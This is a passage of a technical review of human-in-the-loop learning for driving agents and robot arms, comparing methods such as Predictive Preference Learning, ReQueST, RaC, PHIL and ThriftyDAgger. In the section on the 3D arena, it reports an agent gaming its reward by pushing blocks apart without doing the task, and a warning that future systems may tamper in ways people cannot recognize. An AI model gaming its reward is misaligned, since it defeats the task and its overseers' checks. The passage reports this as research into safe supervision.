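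They also never state clearly whether the people who supervised the other methods saw the forecasts. Some details suggest that they did. The researchers set $H$ to 10 for all the interactive methods and told participants to intervene only when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted, with no separate instructions for the other methods. But the researchers also present the forecast display as part of PPL and criticize earlier methods for making people anticipate failures unaided. If only PPL's supervisors saw the forecasts, the 30-point gap combines the effects of the display and the learning rule.

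They claim that the display makes supervision less mentally demanding, but they measured only how many steps the person controlled. Checking a forecast every second could be just as tiring as watching the road.

### Results with a fixed takeover rule

The experiments with trained networks as supervisors are better evidence about the learning rule, because every method used the same takeover rule in the driving task. In the two robot arm tasks, the network took over when the forecast reward fell below a threshold. The table compares PPL with Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which was the next best method in all three tasks.

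| Task | Supervisor's own success (percent) | PPL success (percent) | Supervisor's steps and total steps, PPL | PVP success (percent) | Supervisor's steps and total steps, PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 83 | 80 | 1,200 of 6,000 | 56 | 2,500 of 10,000 |
| Wiping marks off a whiteboard | 84 | 80 | 200 of 2,000 | 58 | 2,300 of 4,000 |
| Placing the ring over the peg | 60 | 51 | 48,000 of 200,000 | 35 | 49,000 of 200,000 |

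PPL came close to its supervisor's success rate on the driving and wiping tasks, with less training than PVP. On the ring task, it still had a clear lead but needed almost as many corrections as PVP. That task requires the gripper to line up precisely with the ring's handle, and even the supervisor failed 40 percent of the time.

Cai and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of PPL in the driving task, again with a trained network as supervisor and 10,000 steps of training.

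| Version of PPL | Successful drives (percent) |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 81 |
| Forecasts from the bicycle model | 78 |
| Behavior cloning loss only | 42 |
| Preference loss only | 4 |
| Copies the person's action in the forecast states, with no comparison | 36 |
| Random actions in place of the person's action in each pair | 45 |
| Random actions in place of the agent's action in each pair | 38 |

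The version with only the behavior cloning loss is close to HG-DAgger with takeovers timed by forecasts. Adding the preference pairs nearly doubled its success rate under the same takeover rule, which is the strongest evidence that the pairs themselves help.

When the agent cloned the copied action in the forecast states, success was 36 percent, slightly below the 42 percent for behavior cloning on the person's own steps. Cloning treats straightening as the right action at step 22, whereas a preference pair only ranks it above drifting, which is more likely to be correct. The versions with random actions show that both halves of the comparison matter. A policy learns little of use from a preference for the person's steering over a random movement, because the agent's actual mistake was to drift.

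None of these versions uses preference pairs only at the present state, so some of the improvement might come from telling the agent which action the person rejected, as PVP also does. The rise in success between $L = 2$ and $L = 4$ suggests that the forecast states also contribute, but does not show how much.

The choice of loss also made a large difference. Cai and colleagues tried three other losses on the same preference pairs. Direct Preference Optimization, widely used with language models, reached 80 percent, but it needed a starting policy cloned from 10,000 steps of expert driving. The other two, IPO and SLiC-HF, reached 35 and 32 percent, less than behavior cloning alone.

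### Errors in the forecasts

The forecasts were unusually accurate because, in most of these experiments, the same simulator produced the forecasts and ran the task. To test less accurate forecasts, Cai and colleagues added random noise to each forecast state. PPL still beat the other methods in driving and wiping when the magnitude of the noise vector was a quarter of the state vector's, and on the ring task when it was up to one eighth.

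Random noise is a fairly mild test because it shifts the forecast in a different direction each time, so part of its effect averages out. A forecast that is always wrong in the same way could teach the agent a consistent mistake. The bicycle model makes this kind of error by treating moving traffic as stationary, yet success fell only from 81 to 78 percent. Other cars had little time to move over the four steps to which PPL applied the lesson. The result is weaker evidence about longer horizons or people who step into the road.

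A forecast also assumes that the agent repeats one action, but a policy chooses a new action at every step. The forecast may show the car hitting the barrier when the agent would have straightened the car after three steps. The person might then take over unnecessarily, and the program would store pairs for states that the agent was never going to visit.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the person always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately, and that they ran every experiment in simulation. They claim on their project page that PPL is robust to imperfect experts, but the noise tests in the paper add noise only to the forecasts. The trained supervisors failed some of their own test drives, which shows that PPL does not need a perfect expert. But a mistaken correction could cause more harm under PPL than under HG-DAgger, because with $L = 4$ the program applies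 it to five states.

### Judging imagined behavior directly

PPL must guess what the person would want in a state that nobody has seen. Another option is to show the person that state and ask. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which stands for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It has three stages:

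1. The program collects recordings of behavior and uses them to train a model of the environment. The model can generate starting states and predict what follows from each action.
2. The program uses the model to generate imaginary behavior. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict these labels. This stage repeats until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
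3. The agent enters the real environment. It imagines the results of different plans, scores them with the predicted labels, and acts on the best plan.

*Trial without Error* expressed the hope that an agent with a good model of the world could avoid catastrophes without first causing them. ReQueST attempts this, with a person judging what is unsafe.

Labeling random imaginary behavior would waste much of the user's time, so the program looks for four kinds of behavior that are likely to be informative. In a car racing game, the behavior with the highest predicted reward showed the car following the road and taking a turn. If the networks wrongly predicted a high reward for bad behavior, this search would reveal it, and the user could correct the error before the agent acted on it. The behavior with the lowest predicted reward showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible, which provided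 examples of danger. The program also searched for behavior for which the networks' predictions differed, such as driving to the edge of the road and slowing down, and for behavior unlike anything already labeled, such as standing still.

The most informative scene may also be one that could never happen. For each imaginary sequence $\tau$, the program therefore maximizes

$$A(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

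where $A(\tau)$ measures how informative the sequence is by one of these four standards, $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the model gives it, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. In the racing game, the most realistic setting worked best, partly because users would struggle to judge strange images. In a simple navigation task, where the state was just a position on a map, ReQueST had to give up realism to find the danger.

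In that task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the corner of the map farthest from the trap during training and in the nearest corner during testing. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never fell into the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on states visited in training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

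Reddy and colleagues designed this task to show the advantage of imagined states, and the program could place the agent anywhere on the map in a single imaginary step. When tests began in the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. In the racing game, it beat them even though training and tests started the same way, mainly because the other methods rarely showed the user an unsafe state. All the users were programs that knew the correct labels, so these experiments did not test whether people can judge imagined scenes.

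Collecting the recordings can also be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues used random actions, which may lead the agent into unsafe states. They argue that the same model can serve many later tasks, which spreads the risk across those tasks, and that recordings of careful people could replace the random actions.

### ReQueST with people in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this with paid contractors. The agent had a first-person view of a simulated arena, where it had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

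Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each while trying to stay safe. A neural network learned from these 160 hours to predict the camera images that would follow any series of actions. The researchers then showed short imaginary clips to a contractor, who drew a curve for each one showing how good or bad every moment was. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge. Rating 700 clips took another ten hours.

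The agent ate two apples on average and almost never fell. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. Across several arena sizes, ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20. The remaining events were all mistakes the contractors made while exploring, so more careful explorers could have reduced the number further.

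Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the training without any recordings in which a contractor had fallen. The agent was about as safe as before, because it had learned to avoid the edge from the low scores people gave to positions near it. In some tasks, no visibly risky state comes before the failure. When a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, the cup is safe until the gripper opens. The researchers suggest practicing with plastic cups, or relying on the agent to stay close to behavior that people scored highly.

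A second version of the arena contained two blocks, and the distance between them determined an ordinary agent's reward. The ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high without collecting any apples. ReQueST was the only method that learned the task, because its rewards came from human judgments of imagined clips and people had marked the area near the blocks as bad. The method depends on people recognizing what is unsafe, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways to tamper that people cannot recognize.

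Human judgment supplied only part of the reward. The curves rewarded the agent for being close to an apple, so the best strategy would have been to stand next to one forever. The researchers therefore added a bonus by hand for moments when the predicted score suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple. They also trained an agent with the simpler labels from 2019, and it barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so there were few good examples to learn from.

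### Copied labels and direct judgments

For the drifting car, ReQueST could generate a clip of the car over the line at step 22 for a person to judge. The person judges that state directly, which avoids the error from copying a label made at step 18. The judgment also comes before the agent drives, whereas a PPL agent learns about a danger only when it is already heading there and a person notices.

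In the arena, these judgments took about 90 seconds per clip, though each clip lasted less than a second. PPL's preference pairs require no extra work from the person, who has to make the correction anyway. A compromise would be to pause after a takeover and ask the person what they would do in each forecast state. This would make the labels more accurate but bring back the slow labeling that HG-DAgger was meant to avoid.

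The larger difference is in the model. In the arena experiment, people spent most of their time making recordings for the network that predicts images, and Rahtz and colleagues do not know how much a real task such as loading a dishwasher would need. Few people can help with some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, because only experts can explore them safely. PPL appears to need much less human time, with 12 minutes of training, but it started with either a working simulator or the positions of all the traffic and a formula for the car's motion.

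PPL only needs to forecast a few steps from a real state, which is much easier than generating whole scenes. But the policy trains on the forecast, so it has to take the same form as the agent's own input. A predicted path is enough for the display the person sees, but an agent that drives by camera would need predicted images for every forecast state. For such an agent, PPL would also need a learned model like the one that took 160 hours of human exploration in the arena, though it wouldn't have to look as far ahead.

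## Is it better to intervene before an error or after it?

A human who takes over at step 18 keeps the drifting car in its lane, while one who waits until step 23 lets it cross the line but records an example of how to get back. The car will probably cross a line again when it is unsupervised, and what it does then may depend on whether it has learned from such an example.

### The case for acting early

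Taking over early prevents the harm an error would cause. Waiting is especially risky when a policy plans a series of movements at once. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the robot may have carried out part of a bad plan before the operator sees its effects.

Early corrections also contain more of the behavior the agent should learn, while late ones mostly show how to get out of trouble. In the humanoid experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the average reward fell as the expert's delays grew. Runs also ended early about three times as often after training on long delays as after training on short ones.

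Without help, people rarely intervene early. In the *Q-OIL* (2026) experiments, eight people experienced in remote control supervised simulated robots and tended to step in after the robot had stalled. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports that participants often waited until the end of the task, when a correction could reveal little about what they wanted.

### The case for recording recoveries

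Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a failure. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1 percent sample of DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings, and found a recovery in only 3.68 percent of the episodes. They argue that this lack of recoveries limits robots on long tasks, where one failed stage makes the later stages fail too.

The value of a recovery is that it allows another attempt. Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt at a stage succeeds, and $r$ the probability that the robot can get back into position after a failed attempt. If attempts are independent and their number is unlimited, the robot completes the stage with probability

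$$p + (1-p)\,r\,p + (1-p)^2 r^2 p + \dots = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,r}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and no recoveries, the formula gives 0.5. If the robot recovers from 80 percent of its failures, it gives 0.83. Over five such stages, the probability of finishing the task rises from 3 to 40 percent, although the robot is no better at any single attempt. The formula overestimates success for a robot that makes the same mistake every time, and it shows no gain where $r$ is zero, as on the icy bend.

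Hu and colleagues expect recovery to be easier to learn than the task itself because it requires less precision. To hang a shirt, a robot must reach one of only a few positions, but to try again, it can move back to almost any position with the hanger above the shirt.

Their method, RaC, starts with a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations. Operators then supervise the robot over several rounds and follow two rules:

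1. After taking over, the operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current stage. A colored overlay on the camera image shows where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations.
2. The run ends as soon as the intervention does. Otherwise the robot would enter later stages from positions that it and the operator had produced together, which it might not reach alone.

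Training is still behavior cloning. It uses the demonstrations, the human parts of the interventions, and any runs that the robot completed without help.

A two-armed robot trained this way hung up a shirt in 78.3 percent of 60 trials after 5 hours of data collection. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75 percent with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate took 89 hours, at a minute each. With 60 trials, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the two success rates are effectively equal. The reduction in data is much larger than any such error, but the comparison is between different robots in different laboratories. When Hu and colleagues collected full demonstrations on their own robot, RaC was at least twice as efficient, which is a safer figure than the tenfold gain they emphasize. RaC also consistently did better than HG-DAgger, which copies whatever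 the person does during a takeover.

Operators in RaC took over when failure looked imminent and then deliberately moved the robot backward, although the paper is often cited as a reason to let errors happen. Without the rule to move backward first, operators in a simulated assembly task mostly pushed ahead from wherever the robot was. Their data contained three frames of forward progress for every frame of recovery, and the ratio rose to about ten to one in later rounds. With the rule, it stayed between one and two to one. A late takeover therefore doesn't guarantee a useful recovery, and an operator can demonstrate one before anything has gone wrong.

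Hu and colleagues also counted recoveries in successful test runs. Policies from later rounds made more recoveries, and success rates rose roughly linearly with the number of recoveries. Those policies had also trained on more data, which could have raised both numbers, so the correlation is weak evidence that more recoveries caused more successes.

### When early is too early

A person could prevent errors by taking over at the start of every run, but this would be an ordinary demonstration, and most of it would show the agent things it can already do. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing in *TimelyDAgger*, using a simulated robot that had to open a drawer and then pick up an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. A programmed expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the run. The number of expert actions used for training was the same for each takeover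 step. After training, the robot succeeded in 42 percent of runs when the expert had taken over immediately and 78 percent when it had taken over at step 80.

The robot could already open the drawer. An expert who took over at once used much of the budget on opening it again, while one who took over later used more of it on the unfamiliar grasp.

Zhao and colleagues also compared three sources of expert data across 15 combinations of task and policy. The expert either performed the whole task, took over after a failure, or took over when the robot's alarm signaled trouble. The average success rate was 49 percent with full demonstrations, 47 percent with takeovers after a failure, and 70 percent with takeovers prompted by the alarm.

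In one block-stacking task, 88 percent of the expert's actions after an alarm belonged to the part of the task that the robot needed to learn. The share was 49 percent for full demonstrations and 24 percent for takeovers after a failure, where the expert had to clear up first. The experiment with fixed steps is better evidence about timing, because this one used a fixed rule in place of a human supervisor who intervenes late, and the expert helped with different runs under each method. Neither experiment measured the harm done by waiting.

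When the operator hands back control also matters. *AutoIntervene* (2026) argues that keeping control after the robot has recovered adds behavior that the policy already handles, which dilutes the correction.

### Previewing a real robot's movements

Jiang and colleagues tested early intervention on a physical robot arm. Their system, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), shows the operator the arm's next movements through a headset. Two colored trails in the room mark where the gripper's tips will go, and the distance between the trails shows whether the gripper will be open or closed. Each preview covers 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds, and a new one appears every half second.

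The operator takes over when the preview looks wrong and hands back control once the displayed plan looks acceptable. PHIL treats every plan the policy produced during the takeover before the acceptable one as rejected. It pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the arm carried out from the same physical state and labels those actions as better.

Suppose a takeover lasts two seconds, or 40 actions, and begins just as a new plan appears. The policy produces plans at actions 0, 10, 20 and 30. The operator accepts the last plan by letting go, which leaves three pairs. The executed half of the third pair runs from action 20 to action 49, so its last ten actions come from the policy after it regains control.

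Predictive Preference Learning copies a human's correction to states it forecasts. PHIL doesn't have to do this, but it teaches nothing directly about states the agent never reached because the human took over.

The preference loss resembles the one in Predictive Preference Learning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\ell(A^-)-\ell(A^+)]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $A^-$ is the rejected plan, $A^+$ is the series of actions executed, and $\ell$ is the policy's ordinary imitation loss, which is low for movements the policy already tends to produce. The method uses $\ell$ in place of log-probabilities, so it also works with policies that don't readily provide them. Training adds the loss above to the imitation loss on the original demonstrations.

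PHIL's training doesn't directly imitate the corrections, so the policy can reduce the preference loss by moving away from the rejected plan without moving toward the correction. Predictive Preference Learning limits this problem by also cloning the person's actions, but PHIL relies only on the original demonstrations to keep the policy from drifting.

The arm had four tasks: pick up a banana, fold a towel, put a lemon in a drawer and close it, and "cook" a carrot by putting a pot on a stove, placing the carrot in it and covering it with a lid. For each base policy, the researchers recorded five correction episodes with the headset and five without it. Each episode could contain several takeovers. They tested every trained policy 25 times on each task.

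The main comparison used several amounts of demonstration data. PHIL, which learned from early corrections, averaged 70.3 percent success, while HG-DAgger, which learned from reactive ones, averaged 44.0 percent. With X-VLA, a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and written instructions, PHIL averaged 76.9 percent and HG-DAgger 57.8 percent. Both comparisons changed the learning rule as well as the timing, so neither isolates the effect of timing.

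### Separating the timing from the learning rule

Jiang and colleagues then varied the timing and the learning rule separately, using the policies trained on the fewest demonstrations. In the table, "cloning" is HG-DAgger and "preference" is PHIL's training rule. The mixed data combine two of the early episodes with three of the reactive ones. Figures are success rates in percent.

| Learning rule | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Mean |
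|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | None | 36 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Cloning | Reactive | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| Cloning | Early | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| Cloning | Mixed | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 | 52 |
| Preference | Reactive | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 31 |
| Preference | Early | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 | 54 |
| Preference | Mixed | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Cloning reached almost the same mean with early corrections as with reactive ones. The preference rule gained 23 points from early corrections, but it did slightly worse than cloning on reactive corrections. Cloning did best when the two kinds of correction were mixed. The preference rule did worst on that mix, no better than with no corrections.

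Chance could explain some of these gaps. If a policy's true success rate is $p$, the standard error of its measured rate over 25 runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/25}$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 10 points, so the 95 percent margin is about ±20 points for one policy on one task and about ±28 points for the difference between two policies. Cloning's 16-point gain from early corrections on the lemon task is well within the 28-point margin.

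The means are more precise because each rests on 100 runs.

| Comparison of means | Difference (points) | 95 percent margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, early minus reactive | +3 | 13 |
| Preference, early minus reactive | +23 | 13 |
| Early data, preference minus cloning | +14 | 13 |
| Cloning, mixed minus reactive | +15 | 13 |
| Cloning, mixed minus early | +12 | 13 |
| Preference, mixed minus reactive | −19 | 11 |
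| Preference, mixed minus early | −42 | 11 |
| Preference on early data minus cloning on mixed data | +2 | 14 |

The gain from early corrections under the preference rule and the collapse on mixed data are clearly larger than the margin. The preference rule's lead over cloning on early data and cloning's gain from using mixed rather than reactive data only just exceed it. With this many comparisons, one or two could exceed the margin by chance. Cloning's gain from mixed data also comes largely from the lemon task, where success rose from 20 to 60 percent.

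The margins of error cover only random variation between test runs. Each type of correction came from a single set of five episodes per task, and another five might have been better or worse. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, especially for the borderline results.

The best policy trained with preferences and the best one trained by cloning are indistinguishable, at 54 and 52 percent. Early timing alone gave no detectable benefit here, and simple cloning on mixed recordings could work about as well as the preference rule on purely early data.

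Even the clear 23-point gain may not be due to timing. The operators wore the headset only when they collected early corrections. During reactive collection they could not see the policy's plans, yet the preference rule still treated those plans as rejected, though some may have been good. With the headset, operators kept control while the plan looked bad and let go when it looked right, so the labels were probably more accurate. A trial in which operators wore the headset but waited for an error would separate the effect of better labels from the effect of earlier timing.

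The collapse on mixed data is harder to explain, since the same rule did reasonably well with either source alone. The two sources may have conflicted. In a reactive correction, backing away may be the preferred action and moving forward the rejected one, while in an early correction from a similar position, moving forward is the preferred action. Cloning can learn both movements, but the preference rule also pushes the policy away from whatever action each pair rejects, so it could discourage both. The experiment did not test this explanation.

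### Fewer unnecessary recoveries

Jiang and colleagues noticed that policies trained on reactive corrections often made recovery movements when nothing was wrong. An arm might reach for the towel, back away and reach again, although the first attempt was going well. They counted these movements in ten successful runs for each of 12 combinations of task and demonstration data. Policies cloned from reactive corrections made 214 unnecessary recoveries (1.8 per run), compared with 21 (about 0.2 per run) for policies cloned from early corrections. The pattern was the same with the preference rule.

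The amount of correction data can't explain a tenfold difference. In the smallest towel dataset, for example, corrections made up 40 percent of the training frames with reactive data and 39 percent with early data, but the counts were 24 and 0. Reactive recordings contain more backing away, and a policy that copies them evidently learns to back away at the wrong times too. This wastes time and could cause new problems, for example if an arm hesitates over a hot stove.

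But the count doesn't measure how well a policy recovers from real errors. The researchers deliberately excluded recoveries that followed an actual error. They also counted only successful runs, which leaves out every run in which the arm made an error and failed to recover. A policy that had never learned to back away would get the best possible score, zero, even though it would fail whenever it dropped the lemon.

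The extra movements don't seem to have lowered the success rate much. Cloning from reactive data succeeded 37 percent of the time and cloning from early data 40 percent, despite the large difference in unnecessary recoveries. Some examples of recovery may be useful, since the success rate was higher with mixed data, but the evidence for this is thin. A direct test would start the arm just after an error, with the lemon on the table or the towel half out of its grip, and measure how often each policy finished the task.

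Hu and colleagues also counted recoveries in successful runs, but they considered a higher number better. The two results are compatible. In RaC's long tasks, the first attempt at a difficult stage often fails, so a policy benefits from being able to back up and retry. Jiang and colleagues counted only movements that served no purpose. A good policy would back away after a failed attempt and at no other time, and one can't identify such a policy from either count alone.

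### Recovery examples without real accidents

An agent can learn to recover from errors without a supervisor letting it fail in dangerous places. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes programs that automatically generate failures paired with actions that fix them. Another approach uses a learned world model to alter successful demonstrations so they fail, then filters out physically implausible corrections.

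Hu and colleagues object to having people stage failures, because the errors a person invents may not be the ones the policy makes. The same objection applies to generated failures, which are only as realistic as the program that produces them. A supervisor could instead let the policy make its own mistakes where they do little harm. For example, the person could wait until step 23 on an empty test track, letting the drifting car cross the line, but always take over by step 18 on a public road.

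Recordings from both places would then end up in one dataset and would need labels. Gao and colleagues distinguish protective withdrawals from demonstrations of how to recover the task, and they recommend recording the purpose of each correction along with the action. An operator who pulls the arm away from a hot stove has prevented damage but has not shown it how to finish cooking, and a policy that copies the movement may just learn to avoid the stove. With the purposes labeled, a training rule could treat the two kinds of correction differently, and researchers could check whether conflicting purposes caused the collapse on mixed data.

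## Can a machine judge when a person is needed?

A person who decides when to take over has to watch the agent the whole time. A car that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours, and almost none of them need correcting. In robot-gated supervision, the program calls the person instead, so the person doesn't have to keep watching, but the method works only if the program calls at the right times.

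Calling too often burdens the supervisor even when each call is short. Hoque and colleagues write this burden as $B = C(L+I)$, where $C$ is the number of calls per run, $I$ is the number of actions the person takes per call, and $L$ is the time lost in switching, counted in steps. If each switch takes 20 steps, ten calls of 5 actions take 250 steps. Four calls of 15 actions take 140, although the person supplies 60 corrections instead of 50.

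### Novelty

A program can call for help when the agent enters a state unlike its training data. The usual way to detect this is to train several policies on different random samples of the same demonstrations. The policies learn similar actions for states with many examples, but their actions can differ in states with few examples because there is little data to constrain them. In a self-driving car, for example, the policies might all steer almost identically in the middle of the lane, but half a meter from the barrier one might steer hard right while another goes straight on. The program measures the variance of the policies' actions and calls for help when the variance exceeds a threshold.

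Disagreement between the networks helps predict danger. In the HG-DAgger simulations, collisions were far more common from states where the networks disagreed strongly. But a familiar state can be dangerous too. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a fork close to someone's mouth, which leaves little room for error even if the robot has practiced it many times. In a MetaDrive example from the robot-gated paper by Cai and colleagues, the car ahead suddenly turned right, and the variance did not predict the safety violation that followed. Relying on novelty also leads to calls for help in states that are unusual but safe, such as an empty road with a strange surface.

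### A learned estimate of risk

Another approach is to estimate the probability of failure directly. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a network to satisfy a recursive equation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if state $s_t$ violates a safety constraint, such as when the car touches the barrier, and 0 otherwise. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what might happen next, and $\gamma$ is the discount. A run ends at its first violation, so with $\gamma = 1$ the value is the probability that a violation ever occurs. Temporal-difference learning carries information about a crash back to earlier steps.

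If the car is certain to drift into the barrier at step 28, then with a discount of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the alarm sounds at step 15, five steps before the car crosses the line. With a discount of 0.9, it sounds only at step 22. A higher discount therefore gives an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when the discount is too high, risk spreads over so much of the environment that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

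In Recovery RL, the threshold $\varepsilon$ triggers an override:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One policy chooses $a_{\text{task}}$ to complete the task, and a separate recovery policy chooses $a_{\text{rec}}$ to lower the estimated risk, with no person involved. Hoque and colleagues' ThriftyDAgger uses a threshold in the same way, but to call a human supervisor. It estimates risk as 1 minus the discounted chance of success, which it computes with a similar recursion that marks success, rather than failure, with a 1.

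That estimate depends on distance from the goal as well as danger. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has an estimated risk of 0.63. A fixed threshold would be hard to choose, so ThriftyDAgger bases its thresholds on how often the user is willing to help. If that is 1 percent of steps, it sets the risk threshold at the level that 1 percent of the states visited so far exceed, and does the same for novelty. The robot calls for help when either measure is above its threshold. A nearly perfect robot therefore still calls in the states it rates worst, and a robot in serious trouble 5 percent of the time may not call often enough.

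### What the early systems achieved

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that had to thread a ring over a peg. The trained robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, where the person chose when to intervene. Without either the novelty or the risk measure, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 49. The full version also used about 44 human actions per successful training run, twice as many as HG-DAgger, so some of its lead may come from more data.

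A study in which ten participants each supervised three simulated robots is more informative about the burden. When no robot was calling for help, participants played a card-matching game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 when participants had to watch all three robots themselves, without the game. ThriftyDAgger also left participants more attention for the game than the older robot-gated methods did. They found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 21 with the next best method.

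Thananjeyan and colleagues scored Recovery RL by its ratio of successes to safety violations. In six simulated tasks this ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, and in a task with a surgical robot it was about 3 times as high. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the program had detected the danger but could not prevent the failure. The researchers suggest calling a human supervisor in such cases. This would help only if the alarm came early enough for the person to react while the state was still recoverable.

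### Looking ahead with a model

A program can also use a model of the environment to predict the next few steps and call for help if it predicts a failure. The trained supervisors in the Predictive Preference Learning experiments used roughly this method to decide when to take over. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe a variant of Recovery RL that checks whether the next $k$ predicted steps stay within the safe set. Here $k$ explicitly sets how far ahead the check looks, whereas the horizon of a learned risk value depends on the discount factor.

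*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined lookahead with human blocking in two small grid worlds, where the agent had to avoid fire or water. The agent simulated random sequences of actions in a learned model and took the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. A person blocked fatal moves for the first 1,000 steps, and then a network trained on those decisions, like the Blocker, replaced the person. The agent later switched to model-free learning, starting from its successful runs.

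This agent had 7 catastrophes in one world and 22 in the other, while a model-free agent with its own trained blocker had 54 and 157. Even without a blocker, the agent with lookahead had fewer catastrophes than the model-free one. It also supplied better training data. A blocker trained on 1,000 of its steps was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for one trained on the model-free agent's steps. The lookahead reduced how often the agent needed blocking, but it only chose the agent's actions and played no part in deciding when to call a person.

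### AIM, AutoIntervene and UniIntervene++

Recent systems differ in what triggers an intervention and in whether a person or another program then acts.

| System | What makes the program intervene | Who acts | When the program returns control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL (2020) | High estimated risk of a violation | A recovery policy | When the agent's proposed action is safe enough |
| ThriftyDAgger (2021) | Novelty, or a low estimated chance of success | A person | When the two actions are close and the risk is low |
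| AIM (2025) | Predicted disagreement with the expert | An expert, in tests a trained network | When the two actions are close |
| AutoIntervene (August 2026) | Too little similarity to successful runs | A person | When the agent's proposals again resemble successful runs |
| UniIntervene++ (October 2026) | Higher expected reward with help | Automated controllers | When the agent's own policy has the highest expected value |

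AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism), the method in the robot-gated paper by Cai and colleagues, learns when an expert would object. The expert first supervises two human-gated runs. The program then trains a value function toward −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for the agent's actions that differ enough from them. Temporal-difference learning spreads these values to other steps, so the program can call the expert before the agent reaches the state where it would go wrong. Without temporal-difference learning, the success rate in MetaDrive fell from 82 to 57 percent.

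With a budget of 2,000 expert steps, AIM reached its 82 percent, while ThriftyDAgger reached 58 and HG-DAgger 61. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is fairer, since both methods used nearly the whole budget for corrections. HG-DAgger's budget also covered the time the expert spent watching, so its agent received only about 900 corrections. Counting that time is reasonable if watching takes as much effort as acting, but HG-DAgger learned from much less data as a result. All the experts were trained networks, which can respond immediately and don't have to work out what is going on when the agent asks for help.

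AIM also relies on the difference between the agent's action and the expert's, a signal that Hoque and colleagues criticized in 2021 because a large difference can be harmless, for example when a gripper is moving through empty space. Cai and colleagues say that AIM calls the expert less often as the agent's actions come to match the expert's. But AIM sets its threshold so that 5 percent of the agent's stored steps always exceed it, so calls become rarer only if the agent's new states score lower than its old ones.

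*AutoIntervene* judges a robot's plans by their similarity to past successes. It stores camera images from the training runs and the actions that followed them. Five times a second, the program finds similar images and compares their recorded actions with those the robot is about to take. If the images or the actions match too poorly in two checks in a row, the program gives control to the operator. The robot's policy keeps proposing actions in the background, and the program returns control after two acceptable proposals.

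The researchers set the thresholds from six successful demonstrations per task that they had kept out of training. Two rounds of corrections on seven physical two-armed tasks gave these averages:

| Training data | Success (percent) | Operator time in control, per task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 31 | 977 |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56 | 466 more |
| Corrections with manual switching | 69 | 180 more |
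| Corrections with automatic switching | 80 | 123 more |

The 11-point gap between manual and automatic switching is slightly larger than the 95 percent margin of error, which is about 9 points for 175 test runs. Manual switching did better on two tasks, each time by one run out of 25. The recorded time excludes any time the operator spent waiting for a call.

In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), most of the robot's help comes from other programs. At each decision point, a scheduler chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the arm back to a successful path, and a planned sequence of movements based on estimated object positions. The scheduler learns which choice leads to the most reward, minus a penalty for using help. Because good help could hide how much the robot has improved, the system regularly makes it work alone for a while.

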